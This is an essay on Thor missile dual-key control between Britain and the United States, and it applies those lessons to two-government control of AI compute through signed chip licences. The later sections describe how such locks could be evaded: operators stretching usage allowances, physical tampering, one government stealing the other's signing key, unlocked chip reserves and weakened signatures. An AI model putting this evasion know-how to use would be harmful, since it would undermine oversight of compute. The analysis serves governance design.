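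Some Thors may have been less than fifteen minutes from launch. Scott mentions evidence that crews raised some of them and held them upright, eight minutes from launch. In their joint article, Twigge and Scott call the evidence contested and add that some missiles may even have been fuelled. Richards found no official source that puts any Thor at less than fifteen minutes. Raising the missiles would have been an odd way to carry out an instruction to avoid overt preparations, because people outside the sites could have seen them.

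Crews may still have raised some Thors, even though the files do not mention it. According to the headquarters record for one of Bomber Command's two groups, nobody ordered crews to arm and prepare more bombers that weekend. But according to the station record for Coningsby, in the same group, staff had prepared every aircraft by midnight on Sunday. If crews did raise some Thors, they probably did not need the American key to do it.

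### Did Cross exceed his authority?

The suspicion that Cross acted on his own comes largely from a 1980 book by Stewart Menaul, his former senior air staff officer. Menaul wrote that Cross raised the force's readiness in the early hours of 27 October, under cover of an exercise already under way. Menaul doubted that more than a handful of people outside Bomber Command knew. By this account, Cross acted several hours before Macmillan met Pike.

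Sagan also cited Lord Zuckerman, then the Ministry of Defence's chief scientific adviser, who recalled that the ministry had given Cross no order to change the alert state. Sagan tentatively concluded that senior civilians, including the prime minister, "were not fully cognizant" of what was happening. He saw Cross as an example of a commander whose interest in combat readiness worked against the civilian authorities' interest in safety.

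Madelin disagreed. He argued that Cross took the measures he could take routinely and covertly, and avoided overt ones that might have seemed provocative. In retrospect, Madelin wrote, "one would not say we should have done anything more or different".

The official records support Madelin on the main point. The exercise Menaul remembered took place in September, and Richards found no evidence of any higher alert before Macmillan's meeting with Pike. Cross declared Alert Condition 3 after Pike spoke to him, and the procedures allowed him, as head of Bomber Command, to do so without asking a politician. Twigge and Scott therefore see no evidence that Cross exceeded his powers.

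Part of the confusion came from the historian Peter Hennessy's use of an out-of-date manual. Under its July 1961 definitions, Alert Condition 3 meant making as many aircraft as possible ready for combat, which would have gone well beyond what Macmillan wanted. Richards showed in *RAF Bomber Command and the Cuban Missile Crisis, October 1962* that the RAF had since revised the system, and by October 1962 that work began only at Alert Condition 2.

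Sagan's narrower claim, that ministers did not fully know what the RAF was doing, is harder to dismiss. Michael Robinson, who commanded a squadron of Victor bombers at Wittering, remembered crews sitting for hours on the Saturday afternoon in aircraft loaded with thermonuclear bombs, ready to take off in five minutes. Other veterans had similar memories, and Scott accepts that the bombers reached this state. Robinson also recalled that Cross had been "badgering" Whitehall for the previous five days to let him order this level of readiness. Scott is unsure what Macmillan understood about alert states, or what he knew of Bomber Command's later actions.

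Macmillan's instruction was partly responsible. He wanted the force ready but not alerted, and someone had to decide what counted as an alert. Michael Quinlan, Pike's private secretary, recalled that ministers did not expect to be involved in the details. They asked the military to do nothing overt and largely left the rest to it. Cross did observe the limit he thought mattered most. He wrote on 31 October that he had everything in place to bring 75 per cent of his aircraft to readiness, but could not give the order for fear of its effect on the negotiations if it became known.

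The case against Cross is weakest for the Thors, provided they stayed in their shelters, because most of the missiles were already in the state into which he put the rest. He probably acted within his authority with the bombers and came close to the limit of what the prime minister intended.

### "Information rather than consultation"

The 1958 consultation procedure did not cover American decisions about Cuba, even though an attack there could have started a war in which the president and the prime minister would have to decide together whether to launch the Thors.

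Macmillan first heard of the blockade on the evening of 21 October, after Kennedy had decided on it. Two days later he told the Cabinet that Kennedy regretted not consulting Britain but had judged that speed was essential, and that Kennedy hoped the two governments would act closely together from then on.

Late on 26 October Kennedy told Macmillan by telephone that if there was no progress within 48 hours and work on the missile sites continued, "we are going to be faced with some hard decisions". Macmillan warned him that any American move at this stage might bring a Soviet response against Berlin. Kennedy promised to telephone before doing "anything of a drastic nature".

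The British took this as notice of an attack. Pike told the other Chiefs of Staff on Saturday that Kennedy would destroy the missile sites unless he received assurances within 48 hours, although Twigge and Scott point out that Kennedy had not committed himself to military action. Pike also passed on Macmillan's view that the consultation Kennedy had promised "might take the form of information rather than consultation".

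On that basis, the Chiefs agreed that if there were definite signs of an American operation against Cuba, Bomber Command should go on alert and disperse its aircraft, to keep the deterrent credible and to reassure the United States. Britain would therefore have readied its own nuclear force for war in response to an American decision it had not shared in.

Sir Harold Caccia had signed the Thor agreement as ambassador in Washington and now ran the Foreign Office. In a brief that Macmillan saw that Saturday, he wrote more bluntly that Kennedy's promise "does not mean that we shall be consulted". He expected Kennedy to have made up his mind before telephoning. If Macmillan then asked for more time, perhaps to call a meeting of heads of state, Caccia thought he could hardly change the outcome, and Kennedy would decide that Britain had tried to "chicken out" at the critical moment.

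Caccia may have been too pessimistic. Rusk had promised to consult Britain, France and West Germany before any decision, and Kennedy had taken Macmillan's calls throughout the week. The crisis ended before that promise was tested. But Caccia had seen a weakness in the British position that dual-key control could not fix. Macmillan could still have refused to launch the Thors, but probably only after an American attack on Cuba and a Soviet reply, when Soviet missiles might already have been on their way to the Thor sites. And if asking for time would have done "lasting damage" to relations with Washington, as Caccia feared, refusing to launch would surely have done more.

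### Macmillan's offer to immobilise the Thors

In a telephone call on 26 October, Macmillan asked Kennedy whether immobilising Britain's Thors during a conference would help the Russians save face. Kennedy promised to "put that into the machinery", but worried that "too many dismantlings" would draw attention to the American missiles in Turkey and Italy.

The Foreign Office had raised a similar idea earlier that day, when it asked the British ambassador in Washington, Sir David Ormsby-Gore, whether it would help if Britain let United Nations observers into the Thor sites. It had not yet consulted the Ministry of Defence. Macmillan put his version to Kennedy in writing after the call. All sixty missiles would be immobilised under United Nations supervision, and Britain would take the lead so that the burden did not fall on the Turks. He admitted that this would introduce the idea of bargaining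 bases in Europe against bases in Cuba.

On Saturday Macmillan turned the idea into a draft message to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and sent it to Kennedy first. Under the draft, the Soviet Union would stop work on the sites, bring in no more ballistic missiles and make the existing ones inoperable, all under United Nations authority. The United States would lift its blockade and take no physical action against Cuba. Britain would immobilise the Thors for as long as this standstill lasted. He called the British offer "symbolic and real".

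British experts had worked out a plan in which crews would take the missiles in Britain and Cuba off their launchers and keep them under cover some distance away, so inspectors would only have to check that the launchers were empty. The experts thought that the Soviet Union would lose little by this, because its missiles in Cuba normally needed four to eight hours to make ready anyway. Britain would have given up more, since its missiles were fifteen minutes from launch, but it had already announced in August that it was getting rid of them.

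Caccia opposed a conference but was willing to have Sir Patrick Dean, Britain's representative at the United Nations, raise the Thors with U Thant, the acting secretary-general. Dean was instructed to say, if it would make all the difference, that Britain would probably agree to an appeal from U Thant to immobilise the missiles. When Dean met U Thant that afternoon, he did not mention the Thors.

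Ormsby-Gore reported that Kennedy was "not happy" about the proposal. Overnight McGeorge Bundy, Kennedy's national security adviser, told Macmillan's private secretary that the president thought it "not yet right". Bundy described the Thors as a card that they might play differently if the current efforts were close to failing. Some of Macmillan's colleagues were also having second thoughts about the proposal, which his press secretary said had an "appeasement flavour", and Caccia argued strongly against anything that might make Britain look like the first to crack.

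Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, later thought that Kennedy had simply been refusing politely. Bundy guessed that Kennedy did not want any British action until he needed it. Kennedy also had a more specific reason for caution. He was considering whether to give up the Jupiter missiles in Turkey, and he later secretly assured Khrushchev that he would. He wanted to keep this from NATO, and a public British offer about missiles in Europe would have made it harder to hide.

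Macmillan could probably have immobilised the Thors without Kennedy's approval. They were British missiles on RAF stations, and the American key could prevent a launch but could not prevent the RAF from removing a missile from its launcher. He chose to ask first, and agreed to wait when the answer was unfavourable. On the morning of Sunday 28 October he was still hoping to propose a summit when Moscow Radio announced that the Soviet missiles would leave Cuba. Khrushchev never received the offer and did not raise the Thors with either government during the crisis.

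## Money, spare parts and the end of the deployment

Macmillan's government had already announced that it was getting rid of the Thors when he offered to immobilise them in October 1962. Neither Britain nor the United States had ever refused to launch one. The deployment ended because of support costs, defence budgets and the prospect of better weapons, and each government had some control over these without using its key.

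### What each side paid for

The United States supplied the missiles, spare parts, early training and five years of maintenance, and Britain supplied the sites and crews. According to the Harrington Museum, the United States agreed to pay all the dollar costs, while Britain set aside £10 million, mainly for work on the sites. In March 1958 the Labour MP Geoffrey de Freitas called it ridiculous to waste that much on a missile that everyone outside the government thought inefficient. Sandys replied that most people "were surprised how small the sum was", according to Hansard.

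The crews cost more than the buildings. In May 1960 a junior air minister, W. J. Taylor, told the Commons that Britain had spent about £6 million on capital works so far and expected to spend £4–5 million a year on running the whole force (Hansard). All but about £1 million of the annual figure was for personnel (Hansard). In December 1963 Hugh Fraser, the Secretary of State for Air, put the total British cost at £30–35 million and said he had no information about what the Americans had spent (Hansard).

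That total is roughly what the site works and the annual estimate suggest. It makes it hard to believe the Labour MP Roy Mason's claim in May 1962 that maintaining Thor had cost £12 million in the previous twelve months alone.

| | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| What it supplied | Missiles, warheads, spare parts, installation, early training | Sites, crews, support buildings, police |
| What it paid | All dollar costs | £30–35 million |
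| Effect of withdrawing its contribution | Fewer working missiles over months or years | No launches from that moment |

### How a supplier can end a shared weapon

Control over spare parts worked much more slowly than the American key, but it was harder to defeat because the RAF could not have seized a factory in California. If the parts had stopped coming, the squadrons could presumably have stripped some missiles for parts to keep others working, but the number ready to launch would have kept falling.

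A supplier can also decline to renew its support without objecting to any particular use of the weapon. It can cite cost or obsolescence, which may well be true. But this kind of control is almost useless in a crisis. If a president had feared that Britain was about to launch, withholding next year's spare parts would not have helped.

The terms of the deployment made it easy for the United States to withdraw in this way. The 1958 agreement would run for at least five years and then until one government gave notice, but American support had a separate end date. In the article on the run-down that the RAF Museum hosts, John Boyes writes that the five years of support began on 1 November 1959, so they would end on 31 October 1964. After that date, the agreement could have remained in force, with an American officer still holding a key at every site, while the missiles gradually stopped working.

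On 1 May 1962 Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense, told the British Minister of Defence that the United States would not extend its support for Thor beyond October 1964. Boyes names the minister as Peter Thorneycroft, but Harold Watkinson held the post until that July. The Americans had always regarded the missile as a stopgap and did not expect it to add much after 1965.

They may also have had a political motive. *Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to Secretary of Defense McNamara* cites a National Security Council directive of April 1961, which said that it would be desirable in the long run for Britain to leave "the nuclear deterrent business" and that the United States should not prolong the life of the British deterrent, except through a missile the United States might want for itself. Ending support for Thor was consistent with this policy, but it did little to reduce British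 independence, because Britain already needed American consent to use the missiles. The military reasons seem sufficient to explain the decision.

Britain could have paid to keep the missiles in service. In February 1962 Douglas offered the Air Ministry an improved Thor for an extra £3 million. But in 1959 officials had again advised against a British warhead for Thor, so Britain would have paid more of the cost with the American veto still in place.

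### The argument over an extension

In September 1961 the Air Council, which ran the RAF, discussed keeping Thor beyond 1964. The next month the Air Ministry told the Minister of Defence that an enemy "could never wholly ignore" sixty missiles with megaton warheads at eight to ten minutes' readiness. It said a short extension, to perhaps 1966 or 1967, would provide a fairly cheap supplement while the RAF converted its Vulcan bombers to carry Skybolt, an American air-launched missile.

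The government's case for keeping Thor was difficult to make because it had cancelled Blue Streak in 1960. Like Thor, Blue Streak was a liquid-fuelled missile that could not move, and its critics had argued that it would be useful only for striking first. Twigge and Scott quote an admission in an Air Council record that the arguments for keeping Thor were "almost exactly the converse" of those for abandoning Blue Streak. Thor was also more exposed, because Blue Streak would have gone into underground silos.

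The Labour Party made the same criticism of Thor. In this argument, a first-strike weapon is one that would probably not survive an enemy attack, so its owner has to launch it before the attack lands, which gives the enemy a reason to attack even earlier. In January 1962 the Labour MP Fred Mulley told the Commons that NATO's whole strategy was to replace such weapons with ones that could survive and strike second. Julian Amery, the Secretary of State for Air, conceded that the government would "naturally, prefer hard weapons", meaning protected ones, but said that soft weapons like Thor were still an important part of the deterrent (Hansard).

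Sir Harry Broadhurst, who ran Bomber Command before Cross, had objected to Thor in 1959 for a seemingly opposite reason, writing that Britain could never use it until "we have been hit ourselves". If Labour was right about the missile and Broadhurst about the policy, Thor was nearly worthless, because Britain would have waited for an attack that destroyed the missiles.

Boyes thinks this underrates the missile, since until 1963 the Soviet Union could not strike the bases accurately enough to be sure of destroying them. That is a good defence of Thor's early years, but not of an extension, which would have begun in 1964. By then, the RAF would have had to be ready to fire on warning, and Twigge and Scott write that any proposal to do so would have caused a political outcry.

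On 9 April 1962, three weeks before McNamara's notice, the Chief of the Air Staff told the Air Council that proposing an extension would almost certainly lead to a concerted attempt to cut the rest of the deterrent. This was a strong argument because the RAF cared much more about its bombers than about its missiles. The Americans made an extension more expensive, but the RAF's leaders already had their own reasons not to ask for one.

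### The decisions of summer 1962

Watkinson replied to McNamara that Britain would phase Thor out. But when Mason asked on 23 May whether the Air Ministry was discussing a phased run-down with the Americans, Taylor replied, "No, Sir." He added that the agreement "does not terminate at the end of this period" and that the government was not convinced that any change was necessary (Hansard). He may not have known about the defence ministers' exchange, or he may have meant only talks by the Air Ministry itself. Eight days later the Air Council decided to end the deployment by the close of 1963.

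Thorneycroft, who had just replaced Watkinson, took the case to the Cabinet's Defence Committee in a paper of 24 July. He wrote that Thor was "not part of our independent contribution to the deterrent" and could never be a satisfactory second-strike weapon. It also required a relatively large amount of money and manpower. The committee agreed on 31 July.

The next day Thorneycroft told the Commons that the arrangements for Thor would end "during the course of next year". Patrick Gordon Walker, for Labour, said his party had long urged this and was very glad (Hansard). Nobody had warned Cross, who was surprised and annoyed. The announcement also surprised the 4,000 officers and men of the Thor force.

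The last missiles left their stations in August 1963, with fourteen months of promised American maintenance remaining, so the loss of American support was not the only reason for ending the deployment. Most of Britain's own spending on Thor went on people, and it could save that money only by closing the squadrons.

The American military also asked for the early return of ten missiles, because Thor had become a reliable rocket for launching satellites. The RAF refused to speed up the closures but sent back eleven, nine of them from the squadrons, and rearranged the rest to keep the force working. The return flights began on 9 October 1962, a week before Kennedy learned of the missiles in Cuba. Since 59 missiles were still ready on 27 October, the first to leave were probably the two spares.

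### Cross asks for more time

The alert persuaded Cross that the government was making a mistake. On 31 October 1962 he wrote to the Vice-Chief of the Air Staff, Sir Wallace Kyle, praising Thor as a "well proven weapon" that he could bring to readiness at will. He asked the Air Ministry to postpone the reduction planned for 1 April 1963 until at least April 1964. A month later he calculated that, without its Thors, Bomber Command would normally have had only fourteen weapons at fifteen minutes' readiness, all of them aircraft.

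Cross's request did not depend on further American help. Under the original timetable, the four groups of squadrons would begin closing about 45 days apart, from 1 April to 15 August 1963. If the RAF had moved every date back a year, the last group would have started to close in August 1964, eleven weeks before American support was due to end.

The government considered a slower run-down, and on 1 November the Chiefs of Staff were asked for a rapid study of one, according to Boyes. That day Fraser told the Commons that he had nothing to add to the August announcement (Hansard). New projects were already putting pressure on the coming year's defence budget, and the early return of missiles had begun. The government also considered keeping Thor as a purely British force, but rejected this in November because it expected to get Skybolt.

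On 1 December the RAF took the first launch pad out of service, at Breighton in Yorkshire, as a trial for the other sites. Technicians had stripped it by 20 December. The missiles were working better than ever, with 94.4 per cent of the force ready that month. The last Thor flew back to the United States on 27 September 1963.

### Did the American key push Britain towards weapons of its own?

Thorneycroft's paper gave Thor's lack of independence as a reason to end the deployment, and the RAF had already used that argument against American bombs. Under Project E, handing a bomb to a British crew added about ten minutes to a bomber's reaction time. The bombs also had to stay with their American guards, so the RAF could not move them to the dispersal airfields where it hoped its aircraft would survive an attack. Sandys and the Chief of the Air Staff, Sir Dermot Boyle, made the more basic objection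 that Britain must be able to start a nuclear war alone, which it could not do properly if half its bombers needed the president's permission.

In July 1960, two months after the two governments had agreed to fit American warheads permanently to the Thors, the Air Council decided to phase American bombs out of the main V-bomber force by the end of 1962. The RAF was accepting American control of its missiles for the sake of readiness while trying to remove it from its bombers. British hydrogen bombs replaced the American ones at Honington in July 1961 and at Waddington in March 1962.

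Independence was not the only reason for the change. By the early 1960s British factories were also making up the shortage of bombs that had led to Project E. Britain also kept American weapons where it did not need to use them alone. The Valiants assigned to NATO carried American bombs until 1965, and British forces in Germany had American warheads until 1992. (By Boyes's account, the older Mark 5 bombs had gone by 1962, so the Valiants at Marham during the Cuban crisis probably carried Mark 28s, not the Mark 5s that Scott describes.)

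Skybolt was meant to give Britain's bombers an American missile with a British warhead and no American key, but the United States could cancel production without British consent. On 7 November 1962 McNamara recommended cancelling it because its cost was rising and other American missiles could do the same job, and Kennedy agreed on 23 November. Britain had abandoned its alternatives and now faced losing its future deterrent through an American budget decision. The cancellation did far more damage than the end of support for Thor, even though the United States would have had no say in Skybolt's use.

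Macmillan met Kennedy at Nassau, in the Bahamas, that December and asked for Polaris, a missile launched from submarines. The Americans wanted to supply it only as part of a NATO force under shared control. Macmillan insisted that Britain be able to use its missiles alone in an emergency, citing as examples a Soviet threat like the one during the Suez crisis and an Iraqi attack on Kuwait. In either case, an American officer might well not have turned a key. The compromise assigned the submarines to NATO except when the British government decided that "supreme national interests" were at stake.

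The talks at Nassau are the best evidence that Britain did not want another weapon with an American veto, at least for its main deterrent. Thor did not create that preference, since Britain already had its own bomb and was working on Blue Streak before the first Thor arrived. Thor would also have been obsolete by the mid-1960s whoever held the keys. The American key probably made Thor easier to give up, because Britain lost no independence by doing so.

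Britain built the submarines and warheads for Polaris, but bought the missiles, launch tubes and fire-control equipment from the United States. No American officer had to approve a launch. The United States could still have cut off supplies, which would have weakened the force over several years but not stopped a prime minister from using it in the meantime.

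## How two governments could share the keys to AI compute

A Thor key had to work once, in the last minutes before a launch, whereas an AI data centre runs continuously for years. Two governments that each wanted a veto over a data centre would therefore need a permission that expires unless both keep renewing it. Nobody seems to have built such a system, but engineers have designed most of the components, and a few are already in commercial chips.

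### The chips

Frontier AI compute consists of the large clusters of specialised chips on which companies train and run the most capable AI models. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how it behaves, and can occupy a whole cluster for weeks or months. Running one copy of the finished model takes far fewer chips, but a popular service runs many copies. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gave more than 100,000 Nvidia H100s, which are data-centre chips, as an example of what a frontier developer uses for training. The largest sites then under construction would hold several times as many.

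Governments can control chips more easily than data or algorithms, which anyone with access can copy. Chips are physical objects, and very few companies can make the best ones. High-end AI chips for data centres made up less than 0.00025 per cent of all chips produced as of 2023, so a rule about them need not affect phones or laptops. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large clusters are hard to hide because they use so much power, and that the number of operations they perform is a rough measure of what they can produce.

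### A licence with two signatures

A chip licence is a digitally signed permission that a suitably built chip needs in order to run. Each licence is valid for a limited time or amount of work. The signer produces the signature with a secret private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature but cannot forge one.

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) describes how a chip could enforce this. The manufacturer would scatter thousands of small circuits, called security blocks, across each chip. Each block would control a simple operation the chip needs, such as addition or data routing, and would independently check for a valid licence. Anyone trying to use the chip without permission would have to defeat most of the blocks without damaging the circuits around them. Ten thousand blocks would take up only about 0.5 per cent of an H100.

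Petrie left approval by several parties to future work. Adding it would turn the design into two-of-two authorisation, a rule under which a permission is valid only if both of two named parties have signed it. A renewal would then go as follows:

1. Each security block generates a nonce, a long random number that it has almost certainly never produced before.
2. The data centre's operator collects the nonces and sends them to both governments.
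3. Each government decides whether to renew. If it agrees, it signs a licence that contains the nonce and states how much use it allows.
4. The operator returns the signed licences to the chip.
5. The block checks both signatures against two public keys that the manufacturer has built permanently into its circuitry, and checks that the nonce is the one it generated.
6. If everything matches, the block adds the permitted amount to its usage allowance. It subtracts one for every operation, and when the allowance reaches zero, it stops.

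The nonce prevents the operator from reusing an old licence. The block should also accept the two signatures only if they cover identical text. Otherwise, an operator might combine one government's signature on a thirty-day licence with the other's on a one-day licence and claim the longer term.

In this design, a government refuses by not signing, much as it could have refused to launch Thor by sending no order. Neither government has a stop button. Petrie explains that there is no reliable way to send an "off" signal to a chip that someone has shielded and disconnected from the internet. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) makes the same argument about any chip whose owner controls what information reaches it.

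In practice, though, the default could be the opposite of Thor's. In one of Petrie's calculations, a chip has a thousand blocks, each needing its own licence. A cluster of 100,000 such chips would need 100 million signatures from each government at every renewal, or about 1,150 a second if licences lasted a day. A computer can do this easily, but no official could look at each request. The governments would presumably set their computers to keep signing until further notice, so an official who did nothing would be consenting. *Resourced Authority* (2026) makes a similar division between slow decisions about what to license and fast automatic enforcement on the chip, and calls the signing key the "locus of governance authority".

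The governments would also have to choose whether a licence limits time or use. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) allows for either. Petrie's blocks count operations, so a "thirty-day" licence permits thirty days' work at full speed. If a government refused to renew it, the operator could turn off less important work and spread the remaining operations over several months, as long as the chips stayed on, because the allowance returns to zero when a chip loses power. A time limit would prevent this, but the chip would need a clock that its operator could not slow down or reset.

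### What exists and what is only on paper

Nvidia's H100 already has some of the parts needed for shared control. According to Ansari, it has identity keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip, a start-up process that checks whether its basic software has a valid signature, and counters that track how much work it does. Chip makers also know how to sell hardware whose functions depend on a licence. O'Gara and colleagues cite Intel On Demand, under which customers pay to unlock features of a chip they already have. But a government might have reason to spend far more on breaking the lock than those customers would.

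Ansari rated twenty ways of controlling AI hardware on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". Off-switches inside chips got the second-lowest rating, which means they need research and development. Control by several parties over the start of a training run was rated speculative, because no prototype existed and nobody had settled basic questions such as what should happen when one party does not respond. In July 2026, *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* still described the enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals rather than designs that a chip maker could build.

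Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need eighteen months to four years to develop secure meters for chips, and that wide deployment would take another four years. If a full lock took about as long and work began at the end of 2026, the lock would reach most of the relevant chips between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

The systems companies have deployed since 2025 track chips. In December 2025, Nvidia announced Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets customers monitor their chips across different sites. On 30 November 2026, it began requiring newer cloud companies outside the United States to install software that tracks their chips' locations. According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), the system covers more than 100,000 chips and estimates their locations partly from how long their signals take to arrive. A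 government could use this to learn that chips had moved, but not to stop them.

American legislation has the same emphasis. The Chip Security Act, which the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved on 26 March 2026, is meant to stop chip smuggling, mainly to China (*Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026). A version that the House Rules Committee (2026) posted in June would require exported chips to have a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether someone has diverted them. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the text that the Foreign Affairs Committee approved, which counts periodic audits at the buyer's site as such a mechanism, so an exporter might comply without changing the chip.

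In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, which includes Nvidia, objected even to these requirements, calling them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Was Feasible, MIT Technology Review Reports* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that the company could meet them. On 3 December the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to attach three chip-export bills, apparently including this one, to the annual defence bill (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Faisal expected the defence bill's text within days. If it passes, the United States will have a law about where chips are, which a shared lock would need anyway, but the law won't require a lock on them.

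### Chip, building or model

The governments could also place their keys outside the chip, to jointly control the operation of a data centre or the decryption of a model's weights.

A data-centre key would need the least new technology. Cloud companies already suspend customers and limit how many chips each can use, and Ansari rates this as deployable now. Two governments could require the software that assigns work to chips to wait for both to approve, and could station staff at the site to check that it does. Many proposals for international agreements rely on inspectors and tamper-proof cameras, and the scheme in *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) starts by gathering chips into monitored facilities.

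This arrangement is the most like a Thor site of the three, with one side running the equipment and the other keeping an officer there. It could also be the fastest, because an operator that respected a refusal could stop a job within minutes. But the operator's engineers can change the software, and the host government controls the police outside. If the host ignored its partner, the partner's staff could report it but probably not prevent it.

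The third possibility applies to a particular model. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that would encrypt a model's weights before they left the device, so that only specified other chips could decrypt them. Two governments could each hold part of what is needed to decrypt the weights. Nvidia's existing encryption of computations in progress is a start, but in 2025 it did not yet cover jobs spread over several chips, as any job running a frontier model would be.

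A key to the weights controls the model on any chip, whereas a lock on a chip controls only that chip. The key does not restrict other models, and by itself it would not stop copies that chips had already decrypted and loaded. If anyone made an unencrypted copy, both governments would permanently lose their veto over that model.

| Where the key sits | What a refusal stops | What it leaves running |
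|---|---|---|
| The chip | All work on locked chips once their allowance runs out | Work until then; all chips without locks |
| The data centre's operation | New jobs at that site, and current ones if the operator cooperates | Other sites; anything the host forces the operator to run |
| Decryption of model weights | Loading that model onto more chips | Copies already loaded; other models; new training |

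These keys could be combined. For example, a chip could erase the decrypted weights when its licence expired, so that a refusal would stop running copies as well as prevent new ones.

### How long a refusal takes to work

The length of the licence matters a great deal for a key on the chip. The following figures are illustrative. Suppose that two governments license a fully used cluster of 100,000 chips for 30 days at a time, and that on day 3 one of them decides it no longer wants the cluster to run. It can refuse the next renewal, but the current licences have 27 days left:

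100,000 chips × 27 days × 24 hours = 64.8 million chip-hours

If the licences had lasted one day, the most that could remain would be 100,000 × 24, or 2.4 million chip-hours.

If each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of an H100's maximum, the cluster would perform about 9 × 10²⁵ operations in 64.8 million chip-hours. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The operator could therefore still train a model with about nine times that amount after the refusal. With one-day licences, it would have enough chip-hours left for about a third of the threshold. The cluster would take just under three days to reach the threshold.

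A short licence therefore protects quite well against a training run that starts after the refusal. It protects much less if a run is already nearly finished, or if the ally objects to how an existing model is being used. A day on 100,000 chips might be plenty of time for a large cyberattack.

Shorter licences make a refusal take effect sooner, but they also leave the governments less time to fix a fault. A chip stops when the signature does not arrive, whether because a government refused or because of a broken connection, a computer fault or a public holiday.

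The table also assumes, again for illustration, that each government accidentally misses one renewal deadline in a thousand. The middle columns show the most that could remain if a government refused immediately after a renewal.

| Licence length | Most chip-hours left | Operations they could perform | Accidental shutdowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 72 million | 1 × 10²⁶ | One in about 40 years |
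| 7 days | 16.8 million | 2.4 × 10²⁵ | One in about 10 years |
| 1 day | 2.4 million | 3.5 × 10²⁴ | One in about 16 months |

This probably makes long licences look worse than they are, since a government with three weeks to repair a fault would miss fewer deadlines than one with a few hours. A system that needs both governments to sign would also fail about twice as often as one that needs a single government. At least with Petrie's blocks, a power cut at the data centre would make every chip restart with no allowance and need new signatures from both capitals.

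Petrie suggests licences that last for days, with emergency delivery routes such as satellite links or couriers carrying storage devices. The governments would also have to avoid signing licences too far ahead, because each one adds to the allowance. An operator who had collected ten daily licences in advance would have ten days of computing already authorised.

Another way to reduce the damage would be to slow the chips down when a licence runs out. Ansari describes a scheme in which they would fall to 1 per cent of normal performance. Petrie and colleagues propose basic rules that would always permit some work, such as running small clusters or models that the authorities had already approved as safe. A hospital could then keep using an approved model even if a ministry's computer failed. But neither government could veto anything these rules allow. Petrie and colleagues also warn that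 if the rules had a loophole, nobody could reliably force owners to install a correction.

### Where the lock could fail

No AI chip sold so far has a lock of this kind, and manufacturers are still producing more chips without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) predicts that a significant share of the world's computing capacity will remain outside any such system during a long transition. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) recommends a census of existing chips, random inspections, and recalling some chips to be refitted. A census could probably find most of them, since a few large companies own most of the supply, but governments can pressure companies to falsify their records. If one partner had a large enough reserve of unlocked chips, the other's refusal would inconvenience it but not stop it.

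Physical tampering is a more serious problem between governments than in most cases engineers have considered. Petrie's blocks are mainly meant to defeat a secret, non-state project with a budget of about a billion dollars. A state that openly seized its own data centre could take as long as it liked and would not care who noticed. Ansari argues that locks for international agreements should aim to reveal tampering, as nuclear inspections do, because nobody can promise to make it impossible. Such locks would warn the other government, but the chips might still be running. The partner that did not design or manufacture the chips would also have to worry about hidden changes at the factory, so the proposals include joint oversight of production and the dismantling of random samples.

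Thieves might also steal the signing keys. Petrie's remedy is to require several independent parties to cooperate. Two-of-two authorisation works well against an outsider, who would have to steal a key from each government. It protects the governments much less from each other, because each already has one key and needs to steal only the other.

If either government lost its key, nobody could renew the licences and the chips would stop permanently. Backups would prevent this, but the governments would have to guard each one. Because the public keys are built into the chips' circuitry, the governments could not replace them after a theft. Petrie suggests using different keys for different batches of chips, so that a thief could unlock only some of them.

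A lock with rules that its operators can update would avoid that difficulty, but it might let one government issue an update that removes the other's key. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes a chip that accepts an update only if enough of the parties named in advance have approved it. If two governments shared the chip, it would have to require approval from both to prevent this.

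The signature method itself might also fail. The *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, which Anthropic (2026) published on 5 December, reports that each company had found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not name the affected methods. The weaknesses do not affect the American government's post-quantum standards, which are newer methods intended to withstand quantum computers as well as ordinary ones. Both companies plan to move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027.

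Petrie's main design uses elliptic-curve signatures, an older method common on the internet but not among the new standards. The statement does not specify whether this method is affected, but it would be unwise to design a lock around it now. Unlike a website, which can change its signature method with a software update, a chip with the method built into its circuits keeps it for life. A government that learned to forge its partner's signature could license every such chip by itself. Post-quantum signatures are much longer, so each block would probably need more circuitry than Petrie estimated.

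Petrie anticipated that a method might fail, and recommended putting several kinds of block on every chip. Some would use quantum-resistant signatures. Others would use no cryptography, only a large store of secret data that the authoriser also has. Each licence for this second kind reveals a little of the secret, so Petrie suggested renewing these licences only once a month. If every other kind of block failed, the chips could again keep running for up to a month after a government refused to renew.

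## What the Thor record implies for shared control of AI compute

One reason to share control of AI compute is to stop a government from using its own AI to take power illegitimately. A leader attempting a coup has usually needed soldiers, police and officials, any of whom could refuse to help. AI systems could eventually do much of their work. *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI*, from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns of a coup in which a commander uses military AI to seize a country. It considers government use of frontier models most pressing in the United States, where an executive order of June 2026 gives parts of the government access to new models up to 30 days before other trusted partners.

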